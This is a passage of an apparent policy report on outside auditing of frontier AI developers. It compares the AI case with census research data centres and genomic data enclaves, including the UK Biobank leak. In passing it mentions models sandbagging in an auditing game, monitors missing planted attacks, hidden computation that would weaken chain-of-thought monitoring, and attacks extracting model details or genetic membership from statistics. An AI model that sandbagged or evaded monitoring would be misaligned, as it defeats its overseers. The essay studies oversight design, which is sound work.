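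Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors if it became public. The company would therefore show it to outside experts, who would publish reasoned conclusions and whatever evidence they could. On this view, even a heavily redacted assessment is much better than none. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all.

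Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, sees a danger in relying on experts' private judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can judge an evaluator who assesses a company and reports only a verdict. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. Published details also let competing developers copy safety methods that work.

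Cotra also thinks that companies' public statements about losing control of AI are mostly too general to prove or disprove, so outside investigators should spend more effort producing their own evidence. Many safety reports have the same problem, which suggests that reviewers should begin by asking what observation would show a claim to be false.

The two positions are compatible for some kinds of evidence. A company could publish how often its monitor misses planted attacks without helping a competitor train a model. Details of how it speeds up training are harder to release, and they seem closer to what Anthropic removed in November.

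### Teams inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. The first at a frontier developer was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

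*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security limits on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends that evaluators have the same access as staff who do similar work, and that the developer give a specific reason if it refuses a request for more.

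The proposed assessments would run continuously, because models and safeguards change too fast for occasional visits. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar oversight body.

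Anthropic announced an arrangement with many of these features on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, workspace and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬 describes.

| Tier | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Needs Anthropic's approval |
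| 2 | Broader than tier 1 | Needs no approval. Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories, and evaluators can say whether they think these were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Close to an employee's, including how models are trained and how safeguards work in practice | As for tier 2 |

Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it has the final say on whether information falls into a category it may redact. METR keeps the right to say what access it had. The public will learn that a redaction removed something important only if METR says so. These terms still restrict Anthropic more than those for the November assessment, which let it redact any non-public information.

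Anthropic excludes some information from the start, including customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. It excludes architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, so a leak would be damaging, and because architecture usually has little bearing on risk. When architecture does bear on risk, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

That reason is generally sensible, but architecture can matter to a safety case. METR's 2025 checklist included an item on how much hidden computation the model did between visible tokens. A new design that let a model reason at length without writing anything down would weaken any monitor that relies on the chain of thought, so embedded reviewers would need to know about it.

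OpenAI's chief executive also promised employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. OpenAI's pilot has started more narrowly, and the limits on what Transluce may publish put it closer to Anthropic's lower tiers than to METR's position. Anthropic's other partnerships are also at an early stage. One partner, the consulting company Accenture, will evaluate models and test safeguards, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face.

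### Whether staff access could replace the weights

A reviewer with an employee's access can ask for almost any test on the model, read the training logs and talk to the people who built it. For many claims, such a reviewer doesn't need the weights. The auditors in the sandbagging game held the weights and still misjudged most of the models. METR uncovered a problem by asking a follow-up question about training pressure, and the weights alone would not have shown it.

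Other researchers gain less from this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that reproducing a test may require the weights. A laboratory that doubts the results of the few people testing inside one company usually cannot repeat their tests.

The argument also assumes that employees are candid, that records are complete, and that reviewers can afford to offend the company.

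Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. That should make employees more candid, and anyone who lied would have to worry that colleagues would contradict them. But Cotra notes that employees stand to gain far more from rapid progress than outside scientists do. Even a candid employee may be mistaken. For example, Anthropic's first answer about training pressure could easily have been sincere, and interviews with people who shared the same belief would have confirmed it.

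METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the 2025 report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This is the company's own account, and it would not cover employees who had concerns but did not report them.

A reviewer with access to every log may still miss an event that nobody logged. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, because Anthropic's claim that it had found nothing concerning depended on how thoroughly it had searched. Google's training accident is on record because Google noticed it.

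During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Longer assignments and direct access would help with both problems. Even then, excluding legally privileged material could leave a gap, since a company might have its lawyers investigate a serious incident.

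The best evidence that reviewers can be reluctant to offend developers comes from METR itself. In its report on four developers, METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, so it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

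METR stands by its conclusions, and its published reviews include strong criticism. In May, it wrote that a section of Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic still announced wider access for METR in October. Five days later, METR published doubts that the methods in a section of the August report would detect a serious risk. The May review is good evidence that a reviewer can criticise a company and keep working with it, though METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that catastrophic risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR says that a developer's most valuable model is too dangerous to use.

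Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic would prefer evaluators to receive money from a pooled fund or a government, but neither kind of funding is available yet. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out financial or operational dependence on the company being evaluated. An organisation that needs a company's permission to do its main work comes close to operational dependence, even if it takes no fee.

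### Levels of assurance

Reviews with such different access should not all carry the same label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, they can rule out material deception by the company.

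Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the highest reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would let reviewers see more confidential information and rely less on company statements. They think the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Embedded teams have probably moved practice towards the second level. The fourth level is close to verification in the strict sense. Reviewers are unlikely to reach it through interviews and documents alone, because the developer employs the people interviewed and keeps the records. They would also need evidence the company could not easily alter, such as hardware attestations or fingerprints published during training.

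### Who can require access

Anthropic, by its own account, lets evaluators in voluntarily. Public authorities have some power to insist on access, but outside researchers have very little.

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Outside researchers get this access only if the Commission appoints them.

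The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to make sure qualified independent evaluators test their models (quoted in Charnock et al.).

Illinois has the clearest requirement of any US state. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. Developers must also publish a description of how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a similar description but no independent audit. A compliance audit can establish that a company followed its published procedures, but those procedures may be too weak to support a safety case.

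Companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone does not settle what an evaluator may see and publish. After METR's heavily redacted November assessment, Mowshowitz backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena for documents would let legislators see what the company redacted, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

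Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would strengthen reviewers' independence most, because a company could no longer end an uncomfortable review by withdrawing its cooperation.

### What companies do with the findings

Reviewers' access has limited value if nobody acts on what they find. Companies sometimes fix problems without saying so. Anthropic, for instance, dealt with many of METR's objections in 2025 before either side published anything. But outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem or ignored it.

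Charnock and colleagues propose that developers name a senior employee accountable for responding to each assessment, publish which recommendations they will adopt, and report regularly on progress. Embedded evaluators could then check whether the company had made the changes. Currently, readers of METR's reviews often have to wait for the next review to learn what the company did about a recommendation.

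## What census research data centres show

Social scientists have long worked with records that they may not take away. The US Census Bureau holds confidential information on households and businesses, and federal law forbids it to publish anything that would identify one of them. Outside researchers can still analyse the individual records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms that the bureau runs with universities and other research institutions. There were 37 in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Another Census Bureau page counts more than 600 finished or ongoing outside projects, though that figure is probably several years old.

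### From proposal to published result

A researcher first discusses the proposed project with the administrator of a local centre, and they usually redraft the proposal several times. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require the researcher to explain why public data would not be enough and to describe the statistical methods in detail. The project must also benefit the bureau's own work, for instance by finding errors in its data. The law allows only statistical uses, which rules out legal, regulatory and commercial ones. The bureau may also refuse sensitive topics. A typical project lasts three to five years.

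Everyone who will handle the records then needs Special Sworn Status, which requires fingerprinting and a background investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. A sworn researcher who discloses confidential information faces the same penalties as the bureau's employees, which the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists as a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

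Researchers in the centre use terminals with no hard drive or internet connection, while the records stay on the bureau's servers. They may not bring in a laptop or a USB stick, and the bureau's staff must load any outside data for them. Handwritten notes may not leave the room. Until the bureau has cleared a result, researchers may not discuss it outside the centre, even with a sworn co-author or only to say whether an effect is positive or negative. Some projects qualify for remote access.

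Every result goes through an output check, which the bureau calls disclosure avoidance review. Researchers should allow at least six weeks for typical results and at least one week for program code. The bureau will not release results that fall outside the approved topic.

Agencies took an average of 53 days to approve a proposal in 2025 when one agency owned the data and 129 days when several did, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, which manages the shared application system. These averages cover all the statistical agencies that received applications. Six weeks of output review would bring the 53 days to 95, so a researcher would wait about three months for a first result even if the drafting, the background check and the analysis took no time.

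The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but its *FSRDC Network Fees* states that individual centres may charge for access. Researchers who want data from the National Center for Health Statistics pay at least $3,000 per project and may pay another $1,800 to apply for sworn status.

In 2025, four other agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets, mostly because they lacked staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its datasets and cancelled nearly all projects that used the suspended ones. The tax authority's statistics division could not bring in researchers whose projects it had already approved. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* found that several statistical agencies had resumed hiring but that staff losses still raised serious doubts about their long-term capacity.

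### How subtraction reveals a suppressed figure

Output reviewers look for results that would let someone work out a fact about one person or firm. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) requires at least three firms or people behind any published figure, with higher minimums for small areas. Suppose a researcher is studying an industry with 42 firms nationwide and asks to release two tables.

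| Table | Group | Firms | Average sales | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Firms with one site | 40 | $2.000 million | Release |
| First | Firms with several sites | 2 | $50.00 million | Suppress |
| Second | All firms | 42 | $4.286 million | Refuse while the first row is public |

The second table looks harmless because it covers 42 firms. But anyone who has both tables can multiply each average by the number of firms and subtract:

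42 × 4.286 − 40 × 2.000 ≈ 100

The two larger firms together sold $100 million, so the suppressed average is $50 million. Either firm could subtract its own sales from the total and learn its competitor's exactly, which is why two firms are too few to publish a figure for.

The bureau also rounds counts, and would report both 40 and 42 as 40. This helps, but someone who knew from a trade directory that two firms had several sites could still work out that their combined sales were between about $89 million and $105 million. The researcher could prevent this by releasing only one of the two averages.

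The bureau calls the two leftover firms an "implicit sample". Researchers have to identify every implicit sample they know of, including those revealed by comparing a new request with an earlier one, or their own results with somebody else's publications. For business data, reviewers also check whether one or two large firms account for most of a total, because even a large number of firms may then give little protection.

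Reviewers also limit how much a researcher can release. Once a project has taken more than 5,000 estimates from the same sample or related ones, a review board has to approve any more. The board also has to approve a release if the sample contains fewer than 30 people or firms per estimate. Both thresholds apply to all of a project's requests combined, so a researcher can't avoid board review by splitting a large request into small ones.

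Agencies can also hide individuals by adding random noise to the figures. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned this for the Census Bureau's own products. The order makes less detailed figures the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. Outside researchers' reports may still use noise if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the researchers' own, according to the bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

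### Developing code on synthetic records

Some researchers can avoid the centres by using a validation server. They write their code on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, and the custodian then runs the code on the real records. The bureau has done this for more than a decade with a household survey linked to tax and benefit records. Its staff made the synthetic version by modelling how the variables relate to one another and replacing the real values with random draws from the model.

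The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes how researchers can develop code on a synthetic file and have it run on the real one. The bureau usually approves applications within five business days, and judges them only on whether the file contains the data the project needs. Researchers download the synthetic file and work on it on their own computers. When their code runs without errors, they send it to the bureau, whose staff run it on the real file, check the output and email the cleared results. This is free and can take as little as seven business days, although the bureau makes no promises and limits how much output each project can have. Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more* describes a project that built similar systems for confidential tax data.

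Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, measured how far the synthetic results can be trusted. They worked at the bureau, so they could run the same analyses of earnings on the synthetic and real files. For descriptive statistics such as averages, the median difference between the two results was 8%. For regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others, it was 24%. The synthetic result had the same sign as the real one 79% of the time and led to the same statistical conclusion 63% of the time.

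Almost all the differing conclusions involved an effect that was statistically significant in the real data but not in the synthetic data. A researcher with only the synthetic file would therefore be more likely to miss a real effect than to report a false one. The synthetic data were especially poor at reproducing changes in one person's earnings over time, probably because the bureau had modelled each year's earnings and not the change between years. Stanley and Totty studied one dataset, built with a method that was advanced in 2003, and they expect newer methods to do better.

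The June 2026 order does not end this arrangement. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the bureau still allows synthetic data for developing code, but not as the final protection for data it publishes.

An auditor who submits code to an AI developer can practise on a mock model, but this is less useful than the synthetic data available to census researchers, because it shows only whether the code runs. A small model that the developer had trained in much the same way as the large one would be a closer equivalent. Auditors could use it to find out which prompts and layers were worth testing. They would still have to retrain any probe on the real model, and the small model might reveal some of the developer's methods.

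### The Five Safes applied to a frontier model

British government statisticians developed the Five Safes framework in the early 2000s to help data custodians decide whether an access arrangement is safe enough. Custodians assess the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. The rules in the Census Bureau's handbook cover all five, although the handbook does not mention the framework.

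| Question | Census research data centre | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **Projects:** is this a proper use? | A statistical purpose that benefits the bureau's programmes | A test of a stated claim in the safety case |
| **People:** will they follow the rules? | Background check, sworn status, criminal penalties | Vetting and contracts, but no equivalent of sworn status |
| **Settings:** does the environment prevent misuse? | Terminals without storage or internet | Submitted code on the custodian's servers, possibly in an enclave |
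| **Data:** what could the material itself reveal? | The bureau keeps names, addresses and social security numbers out of the centres | Auditors need the model intact |
| **Outputs:** could the results reveal a secret? | Minimum group sizes, rounding, limits on volume | Limits on file size, rounding, a check for facts about the architecture |

The framework is useful because it considers the five controls together. Researchers can keep synthetic records at home because they reveal so little, but the real records must stay in a locked room. Similarly, a custodian could reasonably let an outsider's code read a model's activations if the code ran on the custodian's servers and returned only a few kilobytes.

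A developer can do much less than a census bureau to make the material itself safer. The bureau can remove a name from a tax record without affecting a study of wages, but a developer that simplified its model or added noise to the weights would be giving auditors a different model from the one in the safety case. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controls on the settings and outputs.

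Legislators could strengthen the safeguards in the "people" row by creating a sworn status for AI auditors. Developers might share more if auditors could go to prison for leaking. But the law would need an exception for auditors who report a serious danger to the authorities, or it could silence the people best placed to notice one.

### Publishable and repeatable, but slow

Census research data centres show that outsiders can do serious research on records they never possess. The Census Bureau requires every project that uses its internal data to produce at least one public working paper, whereas AI developers often negotiate over what reviewers may publish.

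The Census Bureau requires researchers to document their data and code well enough for its staff and other authorised researchers to reproduce the results. It keeps each project's files on its servers for two years and then archives them. If a journal's reviewers ask for more analysis, the researcher can apply to reopen the project. An AI developer could similarly keep the tested version of the model with the auditor's code and results. Even a modest archive would have helped METR and Redwood Research, which could not query the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

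A three-month wait is tolerable in a project that lasts three years or more, but it would be much harder to accept in an AI audit. Charnock and colleagues propose a minimum of 20 business days for a whole evaluation. Researchers outside AI also find the process burdensome. A National Academies panel warned that reducing the public version of the household survey would undercut valuable research, and pointed to the approvals, costs and background checks that using the centres involves.

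AI auditors could avoid much of the delay if developers, or preferably a public body, cleared them in advance. Census researchers renew their sworn status every year and can use it for more than one project. The validation server's seven business days would fit within a 20-day evaluation if the code worked the first time.

### A custodian with a stake in the answer

The Census Bureau neither gains nor loses from most of what researchers discover. If someone finds that a wage gap is twice as large as people thought, the bureau has no product to withdraw. But an AI developer that hosts a test of its own safety case could lose a great deal of money if the test goes badly.

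The bureau is not perfectly neutral. Nobody has a right to sworn status, and the bureau rejects studies that don't benefit its programmes. But it invites some criticism of its own work. For example, the sample timeline in its proposal guidelines includes a report on the limitations of one of its new data products.

Several census rules would be dangerous in the hands of an interested custodian:

- **The custodian reads the code first.** The bureau cannot change what people earned in 1996 to suit a researcher's program. A developer can retrain its model before the next audit.
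- **Results must stay within the approved topic.** Researchers who want to pursue something new have to apply for an expansion, which the bureau rarely grants. In an audit, an unexpected discovery may be the most important one.
- **Some of the thresholds are secret.** The bureau keeps certain disclosure rules confidential because they could help someone undo the protection. If a developer refused to release a result under a secret rule, an auditor could not tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

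The law also limits the bureau's discretion. A 2018 statute requires the federal statistical agencies to use a common application and standard review criteria and deadlines, publish figures on their decisions, and let rejected applicants appeal. No AI developer has to do any of this for outside researchers. A similar law for AI would make refusals visible and open to challenge, but the pauses of 2025 show that a legal duty is not enough if the custodian lacks the staff to carry it out.

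### Protecting one model instead of many people

Census output rules work because each record is a small part of a large group. The average sales of 40 firms reveal very little about any one of them, and the average is usually what the researcher wants. The law forbids using the records to make decisions about a particular person or business. The results of an AI audit, however, should inform a decision about one particular model.

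An AI audit also has only one subject, the model. A rule that each result must cover at least three subjects would suppress the entire audit, so custodians cannot copy the bureau's main test for whether a result is safe to release.

The limits on volume transfer better to language models. The attack that recovers part of a model uses lists of its token scores, and a single list for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would be 30 times the bureau's threshold of 5,000 estimates. A reviewer who counted estimates across requests would notice the attack long before the attacker had collected thousands of lists.

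No limit on the volume of results would protect the number of activations per layer, because it is a single number. To protect secrets that small, the developer would have to list them in advance, and someone with no stake in the audit would have to check each result against the list.

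## What genomic data enclaves show

Custodians of genetic data used to send copies to any researcher they approved. Several of the largest now keep the data on their own servers and require researchers to work there. The Census Bureau does the same, but with far fewer users. There have also been attacks on genetic statistics that looked harmless and, in 2026, a leak through approved users' accounts.

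### How averages can reveal a participant

At many positions in human DNA, two different letters are common, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of each. To find genes linked to a disease, geneticists compare how common each letter is in patients and in healthy people. Until 2008, they often published these frequencies for every position tested, assuming that an average over hundreds of people hid each individual.

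Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. They were mainly interested in forensics, where an investigator wants to know whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture. For each position, their test computes

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the person's own frequency (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M is the frequency in the mixture or study. Anyone who took part pulled M slightly towards their Y, so their D averages slightly above zero, while anyone else's averages about zero.

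Suppose a study has 100 people and tests a version with a frequency of 0.400 in the reference population. A participant with two copies raises the expected study frequency to 0.406. In a group this small, chance alone typically moves the frequency by about 0.035, so one position reveals nothing. But random variation averages out over many positions, and the participant's effect does not. For versions about this common, with s independent positions and N people, the average effect divided by the remaining noise is roughly

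0.8 × √(s/N)

With 10,000 positions and 100 people, the ratio is 8, which chance would almost never produce.

Homer and colleagues tested whether they could detect a person's DNA in mixtures they had made themselves. They identified every person in the mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false alarms, even when someone had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. The test separated people as well with 50,000 positions as with 504,605. It could also detect someone from a parent's DNA. If everyone in a study has the same disease, learning that a person took part reveals that person's diagnosis.

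The attacker must already have the person's genetic data and a well-matched reference population. Large studies are also much safer. With 500,000 people and 500,000 independent positions, the ratio is 0.8, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reacted within weeks by removing such frequencies from public view and making researchers apply for them. In 2018, it made most of them public again but kept the restriction for sensitive studies. The first rule was probably too broad, but NIH had little time to work out which studies were at risk.

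### Yes or no is enough

The Beacon project seemed to offer a safer way to share genomic data. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, set it up so that researchers could find out which collections contained a variant they were studying. A Beacon only reports whether anyone in a collection has a particular DNA letter at a particular position. According to *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (2017), 23 organisations had joined the network.

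In 2015, Shringarpure and Bustamante showed that someone with a person's genetic data could use these answers to test whether that person was in the collection. They calculated that 5,000 questions would be enough for a Beacon with 1,000 people, and found that 250 were enough for one they built from the data of 65 Europeans.

Rare variants make the attack easier. Suppose a variant appears in one of every 1,000 copies of the genome. A Beacon with 1,000 people holds 2,000 copies, so the chance that nobody has the variant is

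0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

An attacker asks about 50 such variants that the target carries. If the target is in the Beacon, every answer is yes. If not, the chance of 50 yeses is less than 1 in 1,000.

Answering yes only if at least two people carry the variant would not stop this attack. In this example, the target would then get about 43 yeses if they were in the Beacon and about 30 if they were not. The rule hides variants that only one person has, but small differences still add up. Other defences include giving false answers about the most revealing variants, limiting the number of questions, and making users register. *Controlling the signal* (2017) proposed practical protections of this kind, but attacks have continued to improve. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) uses summary statistics to reconstruct genomes in a Beacon, which goes beyond testing for membership.

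### How far this applies to questions about a model

Yes-or-no answers can be enough for a Beacon attacker, who already has the genome and wants to learn one fact about it. A thief could not practically collect a model's weights this way, because the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes and the thief starts with none of them.

Small secrets, such as which architecture a developer uses, are more exposed. A competitor who suspects a particular architecture could test that guess against many approved results, even if no single result reveals it. A custodian therefore has to check each new request against everything it has already released, as with census tables. Per-user limits help less if users can pool their answers.

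A strict enough limit on the total number of answers does work. An "auditor in a box" that released one yes or no a week would take 96 years to give 5,000 answers. But most audits need more information than that.

### From sending data out to bringing researchers in

The charity UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* reports that it has more than 30,000 registered researchers in over 90 countries. After the 2026 leak, UK Biobank (2026) published an oversight committee's report describing how the charity's access rules had changed.

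| Period | How researchers worked | What kept participants' records from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | Downloaded data to their own computers | Nothing; a contract required them to keep the data secure and delete it after the project |
| 2021–2024 | Used whole genome sequences on UK Biobank's platform and could still download other data | A technical block on the sequences only |
| 2024–April 2026 | Used the platform for nearly everything | A block on UK Biobank's own files, but no check on files that researchers created |
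| Planned reopening | Use the platform, with no downloads at first | Limited manual checks, then automated ones |

File size, more than privacy, prompted the first step towards the platform. The sequences took up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), which made downloading them impractical. Wellcome, a research charity, provided £20 million to set up the platform. UK Biobank kept sending out other data for years after the platform was available, although researchers could have analysed much of that data there.

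Genomics England holds genomes from National Health Service patients, which researchers study in its online environment. To take results out, they submit files to an "airlock", where staff review them. Membership is free for academic researchers but not for companies.

All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people in the United States, relies more on software and on researchers following rules. Researchers can take results out of its cloud workbench themselves, but they must not publish counts that describe 20 or fewer participants. An automated system flags unusually large downloads. New users receive some free computing credit and then pay for what they use.

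UK Biobank had too many users to copy Genomics England's approach cheaply. It estimated that manual review of all outputs would need more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 researchers. It planned an automated system instead, with advice from experts at both other organisations. The system would hold files that researchers wanted to export, and an AI-based "decision engine" would select the ones that needed human review. UK Biobank began looking for suppliers in February 2026, two months before the leak.

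### The 2026 leak

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer its records, and one described data on all 500,000 participants. The records did not contain names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

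It traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. At one, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not fully explain the third case. According to the report, the investigation relied heavily on statements from the institutions, with little opportunity to verify them.

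The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank had supplied but let researchers export their own results so that they could publish them. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data and exported it. A modified table of participants' records could pass for a researcher's own results because the block relied on the platform's label for each file, and nothing checked the contents.

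UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes. Under "safe outputs", it listed its review of researchers' publications, which happens after the files have left the platform. In March, a month before the leak, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the privacy group medConfidential, correctly noted that the platform was running "seemingly without output checking" and that nobody independent had assessed it against the framework. An outside tester could have demonstrated the lack of checking by trying to export a table of invented participants.

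UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until it had an output check. The health service therefore had enough bargaining power to protect its data, but the volunteers' other data stayed exposed.

The committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the tip. UK Biobank's own internet searches for exposed data had not found the listings, and the company that ran the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened. Outsiders who review an AI developer's monitoring should ask how the developer learned of past incidents, since a tip from a stranger is evidence that the monitoring failed.

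### Eight months of disruption

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and stopped analyses that were still running. It first told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May. Some warned that they would miss deadlines for theses and funded projects.

In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, set out a phased reopening from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Limited manual checks would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027, although the oversight report's detailed timetable puts the complete system between April and June. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added that outside experts had to confirm the platform was secure, and that the government bodies supplying health records had to be satisfied too.

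The UK Biobank platform was still closed at the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an independent security company had approved the platform by 22 October but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), which announces a meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

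Almost all the researchers who lost access had done nothing wrong. AI auditors could likewise lose access if one of them leaked a developer's secrets, and a developer facing an awkward audit might delay restoring it. Rules for outside access should therefore specify who can suspend it, for how long, and whether audits already under way may continue.

### New rules in Britain and the United States

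On 2 July, the UK Department of Health and Social Care published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). It centres on the Five Safes framework, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank had already claimed to follow that framework, so the guidance will help only if someone checks how custodians apply it.

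An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was ending downloads of individual records, because the old arrangement had relied on trust. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that technical controls also need institutions that are accountable for what happens after they receive access. Technical controls and accountable institutions both seem necessary, because a working output check would probably have stopped these exports but would not have stopped unregistered people from using their colleagues' accounts.

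NIH tightened its rules before the UK Biobank leak, largely because of national security concerns. In April 2025, it barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access data, which researchers can use only with approval. In September, NIH (2025) set common security standards for the repositories that hold such data. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NIH GDSP Details* describes significant new security requirements for researchers who use these repositories.

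In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would specify which kinds of data about people require controlled access. COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies* lists genomic, health and financial information and facial images among them. NIH took comments until March 2026.

Custodians sometimes act without waiting for a leak. NIH acted in 2008 after researchers published an attack, and in 2025 after the government restricted foreign access to sensitive data. UK Biobank was already working on a fix before April 2026, but it closed the platform and introduced manual checks only after the leak. Given NIH's experience in 2008, AI developers could invite researchers to attack their access systems before auditors use them.

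### Trained models as leaked data

Both custodians now worry about researchers training AI models on genetic data. According to UK Biobank's report, there is a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models trained on NIH controlled-access genomic data, or the parameters of those models.

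Models trained on genomic data are difficult to screen with an output check. Software can recognise a table with one row per participant, but a file of weights is a long list of numbers whether or not the model has memorised anyone's data. An AI developer has a similar problem when an auditor wants to export something trained on its model's activations. A simple probe can hold very little information about the model, but an add-on with millions of parameters could hide a great deal.

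### Whether a leaked copy can be recalled

UK Biobank could remove the listings, but it could not be sure it had found every copy of the data. More than 4,000 projects had downloaded data between 2012 and 2024, and about 1,200 were still running in April 2026. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended. Some researchers had accidentally published participants' data along with their code on public sites such as GitHub, where anyone could copy it. UK Biobank plans to use its right to audit deletion, but an audit cannot find undisclosed copies.

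By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed they were withdrawing because of the leak. Most asked UK Biobank to stop using their data altogether, but that does not affect copies that other people hold. A person also cannot replace their genome, which reveals information about their relatives too.

A leaked model is just as hard to recall. Whoever has a copy can keep running it and remove its safeguards, even if the developer trains a new one for its customers. The leaked model will lose commercial value as better ones appear, but if it could help someone make a biological weapon, it will remain dangerous.

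Model weights are easier to guard than participants' records because they are so much larger, at least while they stay on the custodian's servers. A 10 MB export could hold 20 one-byte facts about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers, but only a tiny fraction of a large model. The listings that UK Biobank traced involved tables. Its report mentions no theft of the much larger genome sequences, which UK Biobank had never let researchers download.

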